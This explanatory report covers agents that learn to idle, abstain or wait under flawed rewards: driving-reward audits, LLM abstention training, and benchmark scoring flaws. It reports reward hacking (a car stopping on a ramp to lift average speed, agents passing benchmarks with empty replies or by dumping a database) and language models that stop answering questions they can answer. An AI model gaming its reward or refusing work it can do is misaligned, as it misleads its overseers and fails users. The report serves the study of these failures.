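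One of those failures was idling. Hopper is a one-legged robot that earns reward for moving forward and a bonus for staying up. In 300-step episodes, the time-aware agent learned to hop forward and then throw itself ahead just before the limit, when a fall no longer mattered. Without discounting, the time-unaware agent sometimes learned to stay in place and collect the bonus. It could have earned more by hopping, as the time-aware agent did, so the waiting came from a fault in learning and not from the reward. The paper doesn't report how often this happened.

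### What bootstrapping at the limit changes

When a time limit only truncates a task, the remedy that Pardo and colleagues propose is *partial-episode bootstrapping*, which keeps the agent's estimate of future reward at a time-out. After each step with reward r and next state s′, the agent moves its estimate towards

- r, if the task itself ended
- r + γv(s′), in every other case, including a time-out

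On the two-goal grid, the agent trained this way headed for the 50-point corner from everywhere, which is the best policy when there is no time limit. On Hopper, an agent trained in episodes of only 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours of simulated time. In another task, a ball had to push a cube to a series of targets. Training episodes lasted 50 steps, which was usually enough to reach one target. In 1,000-step tests, the agent trained with bootstrapping reached far more targets than the agent trained without it.

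Bootstrapping at the time limit also helped an agent that learned from a store of past experience. In a grid where the agent lost 1 point per step and episodes stopped after 200 steps, a larger store made the ordinary agent learn much more slowly. The places where it timed out changed as its behaviour changed, so the old records became misleading. With bootstrapping, the agent learned faster and the size of the store hardly mattered.

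The main benefit for an idling agent is that the time limit no longer removes future penalties. The indifference points for the 100-step junction show how much this matters.

| Junction reward | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| Step cost of 0.01, limit treated as the end | 85.9% | 83.9% |
| Step cost of 0.01, bootstrapping at the limit | 81.9% | 0.1% |
| No step cost, with or without bootstrapping | 90.9% | 90.9% |

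At γ = 0.99 the correction is small, but at γ = 0.999 it is very large. Waiting forever then loses 10 points, the same as a crash, so the car scores higher by crossing even if it will almost certainly crash. The estimate is correct for a task without a time limit, but the designer had relied on the limit to keep the total step penalty small.

The bottom row shows a case where bootstrapping doesn't remove the incentive to wait. With no step cost, waiting is worth 0 however long the episode lasts. An agent early in training therefore still does better by waiting if its expected return from crossing is negative.

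Bootstrapping also doesn't give the car any practice at crossing. The car's estimate at the limit comes from its own experience, and a car that always waits has only experienced waiting. Pardo and colleagues note that the method needs reliable predictions, and therefore enough exploration, and they suggest varying the starting states. At the junction, some episodes could start with the car already partway across, so it would have to learn to drive out safely.

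### Language models that can decline to answer

A language model faces payoffs like those at the junction when training rewards right answers, penalizes wrong ones, and gives zero for "I don't know". Declining to answer, or *abstaining*, differs from idling because it is an explicit option that designers offer on purpose, it is often the right choice, and it involves no time limit. Researchers can still check whether a model has stopped answering questions it could get right.

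Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, work out the confidence threshold that a penalty implies. When a test gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, a guess always has at least some chance of a point, so abstaining never pays. They propose that tests state a confidence target t and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A model that is right with probability p then expects

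p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. A penalty of 1 gives a threshold of 50%, a penalty of 3 gives 75%, and a penalty of 9 gives 90%. (The paper prints a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its formula gives 3.) The junction without a step cost follows the same rule, with a penalty of 10 and a threshold of 90.9%.

Stating the penalty in the prompt may not be enough to change a model's behaviour. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) reports that leading models largely ignored such penalties, but that including different penalties in the training reward produced models with different levels of caution. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) notes a drawback: each penalty fixes a single threshold, so a user for whom errors matter more or less generally needs a retrained model or another one.

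#### How answers and abstentions moved

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained models with a reward of +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, and also tried other rewards for abstaining. The table gives the results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that was given retrieved documents and tested on CRAG, a set of factual questions. For each abstention reward, the threshold is the chance of being right above which answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining.

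| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| −1 (same as a wrong answer) | 0% | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Raising the reward for abstaining from −0.5 to 0 cut wrong answers by 7.5 percentage points and right answers by only 1.1 points, so most of the new abstentions replaced errors. Raising it again to +0.5 cut right answers by more (6.1 points) than wrong ones (3.6 points). Whether the second increase is too cautious depends on how much harm an error does.

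Most of the abstaining seems well placed. On a subset of questions that almost no method could answer, the model with the 0 reward abstained 84.5% of the time and was wrong on the rest. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems outside its training, it abstained on only 2.7% and got 84.6% right, slightly more than before training. Wei and colleagues also tested a method without reinforcement learning, which trains a model to copy "I don't know" for questions it had always got wrong. That model abstained on 91.3% of GSM8K and got 2.4% right, so training without penalties can also make a model too cautious.

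The results were less favourable without retrieved documents. Averaged over four sets of questions, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's wrong answers fell from 61.4% to 12.9%, but its right answers also fell, from 22.7% to 18.6%. It abstained on more than two-thirds of the questions.

*TIAR* (2026) objects that these rewards fix the threshold at 50% however hard the questions are. It proposes a reward for abstaining that depends on the model's success rate p on each question, falling from +1 when every attempt fails to −1 when every attempt succeeds. That reward is 1 − 2p, while attempting an answer earns 2p − 1 on average, so the two are still equal at 50%. The proposal therefore keeps the same threshold but strengthens the incentive to answer above it and to abstain below it.

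*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested models on hard mathematics problems at a range of thresholds. At a threshold of 0, its models were as accurate as those trained the ordinary way. Wrong answers fell quickly as the threshold rose and reached zero at 100%, but a model that refused every question would also give no wrong answers.

### When a model stops answering what it can answer

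Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) show in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* that the same kind of reward can make a model abstain from nearly everything. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a mixture of easy and hard trivia questions, chosen so that answering all of them would lose points on average. They tested it on 500 easy questions it had not trained on. In all three runs, the median probability that it would answer one of them fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps.

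The model could still answer the easy questions. When the researchers forced it to respond, it was right 94% to 97% of the time throughout training. In a comparison run, they removed the reward signal from the hard questions, and the median probability of answering stayed at 1.000. The losses on hard questions had evidently lowered the model's general tendency to answer, including on easy questions. A car trained on both busy and quiet junctions could in principle stop crossing the quiet ones for the same reason.

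The collapse lasts because training updates shrink as answering becomes rare. If a model answers with probability q, each update to its tendency to answer contains the factor q(1 − q), which is 0.25 when the model answers half of the time and about 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time. Designers usually add a penalty that pulls the model back towards its original behaviour, but Che and colleagues prove that this pull contains the same factor, so it weakens along with the reward signal. Meanwhile the average reward rises from a negative number towards zero, so the run appears to be going well.

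An agent can escape from waiting, but slowly. A single run with a 7-billion-parameter model collapsed by step 10, answered almost nothing for about 6,000 steps, and recovered between steps 6,300 and 7,900. By the end, the median probability of answering an easy question was back to 1.0, though the mean was only 0.65. None of the smaller model's runs had escaped by step 8,000.

Many training algorithms sample a group of responses to each question and divide the differences in reward by their spread within the group, which can also change the effect of the penalty. If a group contains one answer and the rest are abstentions, this division cancels the size of the penalty and leaves only its sign. A wrong answer then discourages answering as much as a right one encourages it, so the threshold for answering becomes 50% whatever penalty the designer chose. If the intended threshold was 82%, a model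 that has nearly stopped answering would learn to resume on questions it gets right only 60% of the time.

These experiments used one family of models and short factual questions, and the models chose whether to answer or refuse only in the first word. Che and colleagues suggest that *TruthRL* avoided collapse because answering every training question probably did not lose reward on average. That explanation fits the Llama model with retrieval better than the Qwen model without retrieval. On CRAG, the Qwen model trained to answer everything was right 35.3% of the time and wrong 64.5%, so its average reward would be clearly negative at a penalty of 1. Yet the version that could abstain still got 24.9% right, so a negative average seems to create a risk of collapse without making it inevitable.

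#### A race between skill and caution

A model that starts with too low a success rate can still improve fast enough to rescue the run, as Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) found in *Honesty Is a Race*. In their main task, the model had to decide whether a statement followed from a set of facts and rules. It could always collect a small, certain reward by claiming that the statement followed, even without a proof. When the statement did not follow, correctly showing this earned a larger reward. The certain reward was for a false claim rather than an abstention, but it drew the model away from attempts as waiting does at the junction.

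To isolate the effect of improvement, Bottman and Oblomkov compared this reward with a lottery that paid for attempts at random, with the probability fixed at the model's starting success rate. Both rewards had the same expected value at first, but only the real reward paid more as the model improved. In nine matched pairs where attempts were initially worth less than the sure payment, all nine lottery runs collapsed. Of the nine runs with the real reward, five recovered and two ended in between.

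Recovery depended on how far below the threshold a run began. When an attempt was initially worth 95% of the guaranteed reward, all four runs recovered. Their share of honest answers first fell to between 6% and 48%, but the success rate of their attempts rose from 77% to about 86%, enough to make attempts worthwhile again. When an attempt was initially worth 93% of the guaranteed reward, one of two runs recovered, and at 80% none did. If the junction car follows this pattern, it has a fair chance of improving past the 83.6% threshold from an initial success rate of 82%, but from 50% it will probably stop attempting before it gets there.

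The same paper reports a test in which a small model could abstain. The model solved about 70% of the GSM8K training problems it answered, so it should keep answering as long as the penalty for an error is below about 2.3. In the one run with a penalty of about 3, it still kept answering. In both runs with a penalty of about 9, it ended up answering at most 3% of the problems.

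## Testing rewards and benchmarks with an agent that does nothing

A designer can check for idling before any training by calculating the score of a do-nothing policy. This requires the reward function, the time limit, the length of a step and a definition of the null action. The designer then compares that score with those of a good attempt and a failed one. If doing nothing scores higher than a good attempt, even a perfectly skilled agent would score more by idling. If it scores between the two, acting is better on average only if the agent succeeds often enough. If it scores lower than a failed attempt, the agent has a reason to act but too little reason to be careful.

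### An audit of nine driving rewards

Knox and colleagues applied this test to published rewards for self-driving cars. They gathered 19 papers, including all they could find from leading robotics and machine-learning venues, and arbitrarily picked ten to study closely. Only one of the ten fully described its reward, discount factor, step length and conditions for ending an episode, so they got the missing details for the other nine by writing to the researchers. A collision seemed impossible in one of the ten tasks, which left nine rewards to calculate.

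For each reward, researchers estimated the undiscounted return of three drives: one in which the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination, one in which it stays parked, and one in which it arrives safely. Several of the tasks use CARLA, an open-source driving simulator.

| Driving task | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junction without traffic lights | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
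| Streets with crowds | −2,342 | −120 | −31.4 |
| Roundabout in CARLA | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| CARLA routes, reward for distance | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| CARLA routes, reward for speed | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| CARLA routes, reward for speed and clearance | 174.8 | −3,711 | 549.6 |
| CARLA routes, reward for speed and lane position | 599 | 25 | 1,200 |
| Highway | 673.9 | 0 | 1,357.9 |
| Racing game | 532,980 | 0 | 1,065,960 |

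(The crash figure for the crowded streets is a recalculation. Knox and colleagues print −515.71, which omits the car's speed from the crash penalty, but their later results fit −2,342.)

Only the rewards in the first two rows give a parked car a higher return than a car that is certain to crash halfway. Under the other seven, the car that crashes gets the higher return. Knox and colleagues presume that anyone with a stake would rather leave the car parked. They except the racing game, which they say nobody should judge by real-world safety standards. They did not calculate returns for the nine papers outside the close study, but expect a similar proportion to fail.

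The reward for distance shows how this happens. It gives 1 point per metre and, according to the audit, deducts only 0.00002 for total collision damage and 2 for ending up entirely in the other lane. A crash therefore loses the car about as many points as it earns by driving two metres. The reward for speed and clearance has a different problem. It deducts 50 points for either crashing or running out of time, but a parked car also loses about 17 points per second for missing its target speed. A car parked on an empty road easily earns back 7.5 points per second for keeping its distance from obstacles, so without the speed penalty it would have gained points by standing still.

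These results suggest that published driving rewards more often encourage recklessness than idling. Only the junction and crowd rewards could make parking the best policy for a car that drives well for half of its route and then might crash. But a beginner may crash much sooner. Under the reward for speed, a car earns 60 points per step at 60 km/h and loses 1,100 points in the crash the audit assumes, which includes a second spent in the opposite lane. A car that crashes within the first 18 steps, or 1.8 seconds, scores lower than a parked one, so a beginner that can't yet drive for two seconds could learn to wait even though the reward strongly favours driving.

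### One reward worked through

The roundabout reward comes from Chen, Yuan and Tomizuka's 2019 paper *Model-free Deep Reinforcement Learning for Urban Autonomous Driving*. At each step of 0.1 seconds, a car moving at v metres per second receives

min(v, 10 − v) − 0.1

The first term peaks at 5 points, when the car drives at 5 metres per second, and falls to zero at 10 metres per second. The car also loses 10 points for a collision, 1 point for leaving its lane, and a small amount for turning the wheel. An episode lasts at most 500 steps.

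Knox and colleagues assume a 125-metre route, driven at the best-paid speed and without any steering penalty. The drive takes 25 seconds, or 250 steps, so the three returns are

- arriving: 250 × 4.9 = 1,225
- crashing halfway and leaving the lane: 125 × 4.9 − 11 = 601.5
- staying parked: 500 × (−0.1) = −50

All three match the published figures. At 4.9 points per step, the car earns enough to offset a crash in less than a quarter of a second. Even a car that crashes immediately, before earning anything, scores −11, which is better than a parked car's score. Parking would outscore the halfway crash only if the collision penalty rose from 10 to more than 661.5. Discounting does not change the order of the three drives, because driving earns positive rewards from the first step and parking never does.

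The parked-car test misses a weakness of this reward, the lack of a bonus for arriving. A car that creeps along at 2.4 metres per second covers 120 of the 125 metres before time runs out. It earns 500 × 2.3 = 1,150 points, or 94% of the return for completing the route. Arriving scores only slightly higher, so a designer worried about creeping should calculate the return of a slow car as well as a parked one.

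### From indifference points to kilometres per collision

Under the junction and crowd rewards, parking scores between crashing and arriving, so the audit also calculates the indifference point, the success rate p below which parking scores higher than driving on average. It divides the gap between parking and crashing by the gap between arriving and crashing. For the junction, p = 9.1 / 10.9, or 83.5%. This is slightly lower than the 83.6% calculated earlier for the same reward because the audit's crash happens halfway across, after 10 steps instead of 20. The other seven rewards have no indifference point, because driving scores higher than parking even if every drive ends in a halfway crash.

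A probability per trip is hard to compare with human driving, so Knox and colleagues convert it into a distance. At the indifference point the car completes p / (1 − p) trips for every crash, and it covers another half of a route on the trip that ends in the crash. The distance driven per collision is therefore

(p / (1 − p) + 0.5) × route length

At the junction, the car makes 5.06 safe crossings per crash. Adding the half crossing and multiplying by a route of about 20 metres gives 0.11 km per collision. On the crowded streets, p is 96.2% and the route is 40 metres, which gives 1.02 km per collision.

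The audit compares these distances with estimates for American drivers, based on collisions reported to the police. The least safe driver in the comparison is a drunk 16- or 17-year-old, whose crash rate is a rough estimate that assumes alcohol makes a crash 37 times as likely. Under the crowd reward, the strictest of the nine, a car that crashes 2,000 times as often as this teenager would still get more reward by driving than by parking.

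The comparison with people probably exaggerates the gap. Police reports leave out many minor collisions, and people drive much of their distance on easy roads, whereas the simulated routes consist entirely of a junction or a crowded street. But even without the human figures, five safe crossings per crash looks far too lenient.

The car would need about 100,000 safe crossings for every crash to match the drunk teenager's roughly 2,000 km per collision. In the junction example, the crash penalty would have to rise from 10 to about 180,000. A car that crashed once in 1,000 crossings would then average about −179 per attempt, even though it crashed far less often than the trained cars in the original experiment. It would score much higher by waiting, which earns −1.

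### Whether heavier penalties would leave the car parked

That calculation supports the objection that a realistic crash penalty would make a car that is still learning settle on not moving. Knox and colleagues reply that designers can begin training with a policy that already drives well, or add temporary rewards to help the car learn, such as a crash penalty that starts low and rises gradually. They also point out that a penalty mild enough to keep a beginner moving becomes too mild as the car improves. In their view, the true reward is part of the task's definition, so designers should not weaken it to suit a particular learner.

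The reply makes a good case for keeping the true reward separate from any help with learning, but it is less convincing as a practical solution. With a crash penalty of 180,000 at the junction, a starting policy would need to succeed in more than 99.999% of its attempts before crossing earned more reward on average than waiting, so a good starting policy would rarely be enough without some other help. Knox and colleagues did not train any cars, and they leave it to later work to show that agents can learn from rewards that pass their tests.

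The audit can't establish whether designers kept crash penalties low because heavier ones had left their cars parked. Researchers from eight of the papers described how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had adjusted the terms or weights by trial and error until the car drove satisfactorily. A team might well have cut the crash penalty because its car wouldn't move, but it could have ended up with the same numbers by raising the reward for speed just to make the car drive faster. Knox and colleagues write that low collision penalties partly addressed the difficulty of exploration, but they describe this as an effect on learning and don't report any team's reason for choosing low penalties.

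The sample of published papers also leaves out failed attempts. Researchers would probably have changed a reward that left the car parked before publishing it, and Knox and colleagues similarly suspect that trial and error removed the most obvious loopholes. The small number of published rewards that favour parking is therefore weak evidence of how often idling occurs during development. Records of the discarded rewards would be better evidence, as would new training runs that changed only the crash penalty.

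### What later driving rewards contain

Two later reviews suggest that designers still build rewards from the same parts. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) cites a dozen papers that use the simplest safety term, a fixed penalty for a collision and zero otherwise. Designers commonly reward progress by distance or speed at each step. Most of the reviewed papers add the terms together without weights to settle conflicts between safety and progress.

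In their review, Abouelazm and colleagues also warn that a car blocked by an obstacle might crash into it because the penalties for waiting eventually exceed the penalty for a collision. Their warning is not independent confirmation of the audit, since they cite Knox and colleagues for it and cover at least five of the same ten papers. The audit's checks were the only method they found for validating a driving reward, and they doubt that anyone could apply them by hand to every situation that arises in traffic.

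*A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) covers about 100 papers that use CARLA. The counts below come from its lists of papers by reward term.

| Reward term | Papers listed |
|---|---|
| Collision | 72 |
| Speed control | 59 |
| Reaching the goal | 26 |
| Distance travelled or progress | 14 |
| Penalty for running out of time | 4 |

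Speed terms are more than twice as common as rewards for reaching the goal. Time-out penalties are rare, although the review lists 41 papers that end episodes at a limit on time or steps. Without a time-out penalty, a parked car loses reward only through the other terms.

The review lists fifteen papers under collision but not under speed, goal or progress. These would be good candidates for calculating the reward of an agent that does nothing, because a parked car might avoid the main penalty without giving up any reward. Some of the fifteen may encourage movement through a term that the review classifies differently. Another of the fifteen gives a small bonus for every step without a collision, which a safely parked car would also receive.

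Counting reward terms does not show whether later designers corrected the problems in the audit. The three returns depend on the size of each reward, the time limit and the length of the route, but Delavari and colleagues record which terms a paper uses, not their weights. They put a paper with a collision penalty of 10 in the same category as one with a penalty of 10,000.

### Language-model agents that pass by doing nothing

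A do-nothing baseline can also expose mistakes in a benchmark, a set of tasks with a fixed method of scoring. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) examines ten benchmarks for AI agents that use tools to carry out tasks. One of them, τ-bench, tests whether an agent can handle a user's requests while following a company's rules. The agent can look up information and change records, for example to book a flight.

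Some τ-bench tasks are deliberately impossible. For example, a user may ask to change a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should recognise that the rules forbid this and refuse. The benchmark scores these tasks by checking that the records have not changed, so an agent that returns only empty replies passes without reading the rules or answering the user.

These tasks make up 38% of the airline set and 6% of the retail set, so the empty agent gets those scores. An agent built on GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, scored 35% on the airline tasks, 3 percentage points less than the empty agent. The GPT-4o agent may still have completed bookings that the empty agent could not, while failing some impossible tasks by making changes it should have refused. Separate scores for possible and impossible tasks would show this difference, which a single total hides.

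Zhu and colleagues found a similar fault in WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites. When the expected answer was "N/A", the language model judge accepted an empty reply as correct. They estimate that WebArena overstates performance by 1.4% to 5.2%, but that range also includes other scoring faults, so the share due to empty replies is unclear.

An agent can also exploit weak scoring by doing too much. In 2% of τ-bench's airline tasks and 3.6% of its retail tasks, the scorer checks whether a piece of text from the database appears anywhere in the agent's reply. An agent that prints the whole database passes these tasks without finding the answer. A do-nothing test would miss this fault, so Zhu and colleagues also check whether an agent can pass by listing every possible answer.

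The empty agent is a trivial program for testing the scoring, so its 38% score reveals a flaw in the benchmark rather than a habit learned in training. Leaving the ticket alone is the correct outcome, but the benchmark gives credit for it without checking that the agent understood why. A scorer could require a clear refusal as well as unchanged records. Zhu and colleagues recommend that benchmark developers choose expected outcomes that an agent is unlikely to reach through trivial actions, and report suitable baselines alongside their results.

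The flaw would matter more if someone used the airline score as a training reward. An agent that passed fewer than 38% of the tasks could then raise its average by doing nothing.

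## Driving: agents that stop, creep or never merge

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained simulated self-driving cars to join a highway from a ramp. Small neural networks learned to merge, but larger ones stopped on the ramp because the reward depended on the average speed of the traffic, not because they were avoiding a crash.

### A car that stopped to speed up the traffic

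Most cars in the simulation followed a fixed model of human driving. They went as fast as they could and slowed down when they got too close to the car in front. The trained policy set the acceleration of each self-driving car based on the position and speed of that car and of the cars directly ahead and behind.

Pan and colleagues wanted short journeys and little acceleration, so their *true reward* measures both. To study the effects of a flawed reward, they trained the policy on a *proxy reward* that replaced journey time with average speed. The two measures look interchangeable because faster traffic usually means shorter journeys.

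The small networks merged the car onto the highway, which slowed traffic slightly. The larger networks stopped it on the ramp, so the highway cars no longer had to make room. Those cars far outnumbered the stopped one, so the average speed rose. The average journey time also rose, because the people in the stopped car were stuck.

An invented example shows how average speed and average journey time can rise together. Suppose 20 cars are travelling along the highway at 25 metres per second, and another is waiting on the ramp. If it merges and all 21 cars then travel at 23 metres per second, the average speed is 23. If it stays on the ramp, the average is 20 × 25 / 21 = 23.8. Over 600 metres, every car takes 26 seconds if the waiting car merges. If it doesn't, the highway cars take only 24 seconds, but if the waiting car is stuck for five minutes, the average journey takes 37 seconds.

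With N highway cars travelling at speed v, stopping on the ramp gives the higher average speed whenever merging would slow everyone by more than

v / (N + 1)

That is 1.2 metres per second for 20 cars at 25 metres per second, and 0.25 for 100 cars. On a busy road, even a slight disturbance therefore makes stopping the better choice under this reward.

#### Why the larger networks stopped

Across their tasks, Pan and colleagues varied the width and depth of the networks, which changed the number of parameters by a factor of between 100 and 10,000. In the merge, behaviour changed abruptly past a certain network size. The proxy reward rose quickly and the true reward fell quickly, which the paper calls a *phase transition*. These networks were tiny by current standards. The one that the researchers trusted to merge acceptably had a single hidden layer of four units.

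At the junction, a more skilled agent has no reason to idle. On the ramp, however, the more capable networks learned to stop, which scored higher than merging. The smaller networks had already shown that merging was possible, so the stopped car is clearly a reward hack rather than justified caution or a result of getting stuck during training.

The abruptness matters for testing, because a designer who tried only small networks would have seen the cars merge and the true reward not fall. But this particular flaw was easy to find in other ways. Pan and colleagues measured the correlation between the proxy and true rewards over 30 drives, and this was the only reward in the four environments they tested where it was negative. Calculating the proxy reward of a parked car, as in the audit of driving rewards, could also have exposed the flaw.

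The problem was harder to detect from the policy's actions alone. The researchers built three detectors that compared a policy's choices with those of the trusted network, and tested them on 23 policies from this merge, 7 of which were problematic. Given one problematic and one acceptable policy, the detectors rated the problematic one as more suspicious 53%, 55% and 71% of the time. Random guessing would do so 50% of the time.

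### Crashes and time-outs at junctions

A car can avoid crashing at a junction by never setting off, so a low crash rate can come from good driving or from waiting. Readers can tell which if crashes and time-outs are reported separately. Leng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, report the share of cars that were "frozen", having neither crashed nor arrived after 25 seconds. Isele and colleagues report only successes and crashes, but the remaining trials must be time-outs. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025) lists successes, collisions and departures from the road, which together account for almost every trial.

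The table combines results from the three studies. It counts leaving the road as a crash, as Leng and colleagues do.

| Junction and driver | Succeeded | Crashed | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Isele and colleagues, six lanes** | | | |
| Rule-based | 39.2% | 0.0% | 60.8% |
| Trained, sets speed throughout | 83.0% | 1.4% | 15.7% |
| Trained, chooses when to go | 98.5% | 0.8% | 0.7% |
| **Isele and colleagues, view blocked for 90 metres** | | | |
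| Rule-based, can edge forward | 87.6% | 0.0% | 12.4% |
| Trained, chooses when to go | 26.3% | 27.9% | 45.8% |
| Trained, can edge forward | 96.3% | 3.7% | 0.0% |
| **Leng and colleagues, left turn** | | | |
| Basic trained driver | 79.2% | 20.4% | 0.4% |
| With safety module | 84.2% | 13.2% | 2.6% |
| With safety module and better network | 95.8% | 2.8% | 1.4% |
| ***Balancing Progress and Safety*, densest traffic** | | | |
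| Trained with the full reward | 48.4% | 51.6% | 0.0% |

The two rule-based drivers rank first if only crashes are counted, although one of them timed out in most of its trials. The drivers' timeout rates differ noticeably only in difficult traffic. In the four easier scenarios that Isele and colleagues tested, no driver timed out in more than 0.6% of trials.

The trained driver that set its speed throughout the six-lane crossing rarely crashed but timed out in a substantial number of trials. It had the same rewards as the junction example, but they probably don't explain its waiting. It succeeded in 98.4% of the trials that did not time out, far above the indifference point, so it should have gained by crossing more often. Traffic without a safe gap may have caused some of the time-outs, but such traffic must have been rare, because the driver that only chose when to go timed out in just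 0.7% of trials on the same road.

A more likely explanation is incomplete learning. Isele and colleagues say that the network controlling speed learned more slowly and at first performed considerably worse. To catch up, it needed an extra input, the time to collision for each car, and a million training simulations instead of 250,000.

#### Waiting when the view is blocked

Isele and colleagues' experiment with blocked views shows that a falling crash rate can be misleading. The table covers the trained driver that could only wait or go.

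| Length of obstruction | Succeeded | Crashed | Timed out | Success rate when it went |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 metres | 70.7% | 29.2% | 0.1% | 71% |
| 60 metres | 57.2% | 36.7% | 6.2% | 61% |
| 90 metres | 26.3% | 27.9% | 45.8% | 49% |

When the obstruction grew from 60 to 90 metres, the car could see less and went less often. Its crash rate fell by almost 9 percentage points, even though it crashed in a larger share of its attempts. The crash rate alone is therefore a misleading measure of how safely the car drove.

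The reward would encourage roughly this kind of waiting. If this experiment kept the rewards of the first, its limit of 300 steps puts the indifference point at the 65.5% calculated earlier. The car's success rate was above that point only with the shortest obstruction, and it timed out more often as the rate fell further below it. At 90 metres, the car timed out in almost half of its trials, but its average return was still −4.3 at best, lower than the −3 it would have received for never going.

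This waiting is closer to justified caution than to a reward hack, because the car could not improve its view. When another trained driver could edge forward before deciding, the time-outs disappeared. The comparison is approximate, because the success rates are averages over many situations and the car may have judged some gaps much better than others.

#### Crashes that became freezes

Leng and colleagues use a reward that is much less favourable to waiting. A car gets 100 for reaching its destination and loses 50 for a crash. It also gets a penalty at each step that grows with the square of the remaining distance, so waiting far from the destination greatly reduces its total reward.

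Two of the standard learning algorithms in the comparison never froze in left turns, but they crashed in 31.4% and 38.4% of them. Leng and colleagues think the comparison algorithms drove fast to avoid accumulating more negative rewards. This is the opposite of idling, and it resembles the long version of the junction task, where a car can score higher by crashing than by waiting.

Leng and colleagues added a safety module to reduce crashes. It predicts where nearby cars will be over the next few moments, enlarges their outlines to allow for error, and estimates the risk of a collision. If the estimated risk of the driver's chosen action exceeds a limit, the module adjusts the action in small steps until the estimate falls below the limit or the module runs out of attempts.

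In left turns, adding this module to the basic driver reduced crashes by 7.2 percentage points. Successes rose by 5.0 points and freezes by 2.2, so about three in ten of the avoided crashes became freezes. That share was higher for a driver with a better network, which could focus on the most relevant cars. The module cut that driver's crashes from 4.8% to 2.8%, but successes rose by only 0.6 points while freezes rose from 0 to 1.4%.

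In a test of 500 left turns, that last comparison amounts to ten fewer crashes, seven more freezes and three more successes. These differences are small, and chance could account for much of them. When the basic driver went straight or turned right, the module reduced both crashes and freezes. Greater caution can therefore make a car wait more, but better judgement of risk can also help it get through.

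A freeze caused by the module is not a reward hack either. The module overrides actions that seem too risky, regardless of their reward, so a car may stop even when going would earn more.

#### Studies where waiting is absent or hidden

The cars in *Balancing Progress and Safety* hardly ever timed out. In the densest traffic, more than half crashed or left the road. Simpler versions of the reward led to even more failures, but time-outs still occurred in at most about 1% of trials. Trained agents can therefore perform very badly at junctions without learning to wait.

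Other studies use measures that can't separate crashes from waiting until the time limit. *Compact Latent Coordination for Autonomous Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (2026) counts a trial as a success only if every car crosses within 50 steps, and defines the "collision rate" as 100% minus the success rate. A trial in which one car waits until the limit therefore raises the collision rate even if nobody crashes. The paper also counts actual collisions during training, but that count doesn't show how often the cars waited.

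### Rewards that teach a car to stop

*CaRL* (2025) describes an agent trained with a driving reward called Roach that learned, early in training, to wait at a green light. Once the light turned red again, the agent received large rewards for its speed, apparently because zero is the correct speed at a red light. Waiting also carried no risk of a crash.

Suppose a car earns 1 point per step for driving at the right speed or for standing at a red light, and nothing for standing at a green one. If the light is red half of the time, waiting through an episode of 1,000 steps earns 500 points. A beginner that would crash after 300 steps earns only 300 by driving, so it does better to wait. A skilled driver that lasts the whole episode earns close to 1,000. With these numbers, an agent can settle on waiting before it learns to drive well, which fits the fact that the waiting appeared early in training.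 *CaRL* mentions the behavior as an example without reporting a rate, so it is unclear how many agents learned to wait or for how long.

The same paper describes a different reason for stopping under the Roach reward. The car's route was chosen in advance and changed lanes at fixed places, and the episode ended if the car moved more than 3.5 metres from the chosen lane. If another vehicle was in the way, the car had to stop and wait for it to pass, even on a highway. Stopping was reasonable under this rule but would be dangerous in real traffic. The car often failed to stop and hit the other vehicle.

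Penalties for breaking traffic rules can also make a car stop too soon. *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026) first penalized a car for failing to brake within a set distance of a red light or pedestrian crossing. The car stopped too early, and with a shorter distance it broke the rule without being penalized. A later version of the reward gives a moderate bonus for a correct stop and an equal penalty for an unnecessary one.

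A car can also idle by leaving the road. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026) reports that in SMARTS, a driving simulator, a car that drives off the road may stay there until the episode ends, which severely hinders learning. Designers often set a smaller penalty for breaking a traffic rule than for a collision. The paper warns that a car may then drive off the road to take the smaller penalty instead of learning to avoid other cars. A check for cars parked in their lane would miss this behavior.

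*Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025), which trains a driving policy among copies of itself, suggests how crash penalties can discourage movement in general. Early in training, a car is much more likely to hit something than to reach its goal, so most of the learning signal is negative. The algorithm then makes the actions that led to crashes, such as accelerating, less likely. The paper describes an alternative with no explicit penalty, in which a crash only prevents the car from reaching its goal. Waiting then has no advantage over a failed attempt, as in the Queue of Cars task, but a car with little chance of success has no reason to be careful.

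### Do cars learn to avoid merging?

The hack Pan and colleagues found doesn't seem typical of merging studies, but some of those studies would not reveal it. In Lubars, Gupta and colleagues (2020), *Combining Reinforcement Learning with Model Predictive Control for On-Ramp Merging*, a car had 100 seconds to join heavy traffic from a ramp. Every reported trial ended in a merge or a crash, so none timed out.

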